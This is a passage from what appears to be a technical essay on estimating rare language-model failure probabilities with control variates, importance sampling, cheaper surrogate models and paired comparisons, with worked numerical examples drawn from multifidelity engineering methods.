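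Using h as a control can be better than using it as a proposal when h is far too low on some risky inputs. Suppose two topics each make up 1% of inputs, with π(x) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ on both and zero elsewhere. The function h is correct on the first topic but equals 5 × 10⁻⁹ on all other inputs, which is 10,000 times too low on the second topic. With 100,000 inputs, averaging π(x) has a relative standard error of 2.2%, and using h as a control reduces it to 1.6%. Using h as a proposal raises it to 16%, because only about ten of the draws come from the second topic and each has a very large weight. A poor control does little harm, since the best β is zero when h is uncorrelated with π(x).

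Pham and Gorodetsky use the same approximation as both a proposal and a control variate. In their engineering examples, this reduced the variance by up to 50% compared with using it only as a proposal. The extra reduction disappears as the proposal q(x) approaches exact proportionality to p(x)h(x), because the weighted value h(x)p(x)/q(x) becomes the same on every draw, leaving no sampling error to correct.

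### A smaller model as the control

The control could also be the probability that a smaller language model assigns to the target. Its mean is unknown, but the evaluator can estimate it with little computation by running the smaller model on many more inputs. Engineers do the same with pairs of simulators, one of which needs much less computation than the other. One of Pham and Gorodetsky's examples is a beam whose stiffness varies from place to place. The simpler simulator uses a coarser grid and a single stiffness for the whole beam, and it takes about one-eleventh of the computation.

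Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give a formula for the benefit when the evaluator divides a fixed budget optimally between the models. With one cheap model that costs a fraction c of the expensive one, the variance is multiplied by

[√(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²)]².

If the smaller model uses 1% as much compute per input as the larger one and the correlation is 0.9, the variance falls by 72%. The evaluator would run the smaller model on about 21 times as many inputs as the larger one. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by only 16%. If the correlation is 0.5 and the smaller model uses 10% as much compute, the variance rises by 5%, so it would be better to use the whole compute budget on the larger model.

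The correlation in the formula is between probabilities, and it can be much lower than the correlation between their logarithms. If ln π(x) is normal with a variance of 4.5 for both models and the logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, the probabilities have a correlation of 0.63. If the second model uses 1% as much compute as the first, the variance then falls by 30%. If the evaluator instead counts failures in sampled outputs from both models, the correlation is about 0.00006 when μ is one in a million for each.

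Adding more low-compute models may not help much. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) points out that each model's contribution depends on all the others in the estimator.

A developer who tests successive versions of a model may already have a good estimate of the control's mean. *HERO* (2026) uses features of the prompts as controls and takes their averages from earlier rounds of testing. An older model's π(x) could also serve as a control if the developer had computed it on millions of prompts. But if the distribution of prompts has since changed, the old mean is wrong and the correction adds bias.

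### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. Running both on the same inputs and subtracting π_B(x) from π_A(x) works like a control variate with β = 1, because a sample with too many risky inputs raises both averages. According to Miller, this reduces the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(π_A, π_B)/n compared with using separate inputs. In his example, the scores of two models are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12 divided by n. (Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his own formula gives half.)

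For rare outputs, pairing helps only if the evaluator uses exact probabilities. If two models have the log-normal probabilities just described and each has an overall probability of one in a million, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 63% with exact probabilities, but by less than 0.01% with sampled outputs. The outputs are sampled independently even when the inputs are the same, so their noise doesn't cancel.

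Miller also gives a formula for the number of inputs needed to detect a difference. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% false-positive rate. Counting failures takes about 47 million inputs. Averaging exact probabilities takes about 3,500 inputs per model without pairing and 1,700 with it. The last two figures are probably too low, because the formula assumes averages are normally distributed, and averages of such skewed probabilities approach a normal distribution slowly.

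### Predicting failures under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, all the variance is between inputs, so a control could in principle remove all of it, but only if h predicted exactly which inputs fail. Chaudhuri and Willcox likewise note that when simulators are used to estimate a failure probability, a strong correlation between the two models' raw outputs isn't enough, because the models need to classify the same inputs as failures.

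In Pham and Gorodetsky's simplest example, the input is one standard normal variable, x. The real system fails when x exceeds 3, and the faster model fails when x exceeds 2.8. Their limit-state functions, 3 − x and 2.8 − x, are perfectly correlated, but the faster model fails almost twice as often. The squared correlation between the two failure indicators is only 0.53, so under ordinary sampling, using the faster model as a control variate removes about half the variance.

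Even the exact margin g(x) is a poor control. In the earlier example, g is normal with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the failure probability is one in a million. The margin determines whether each input fails, but its squared correlation with the failure indicator is only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, because nearly all the variation in g is among inputs that are far from failing.

A surrogate that roughly locates the failures is therefore much more useful as a proposal than as a control variate. Suppose it flags one input in 10,000, and the flagged inputs include every one of the one-in-a-million failures. As a control variate, it removes about 1% of the variance, so a relative standard error of 10% still takes about 99 million runs of the full model. If the evaluator runs the full model only on flagged inputs, 1% of them fail, and about 9,900 runs give the same standard error. Finding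 that many flagged inputs by ordinary sampling takes about 99 million runs of the surrogate, which is worthwhile only if each run takes very little compute. If the surrogate misses some of the failures, this estimate will be too low however many inputs the evaluator runs, but the control variate estimate will still be unbiased.
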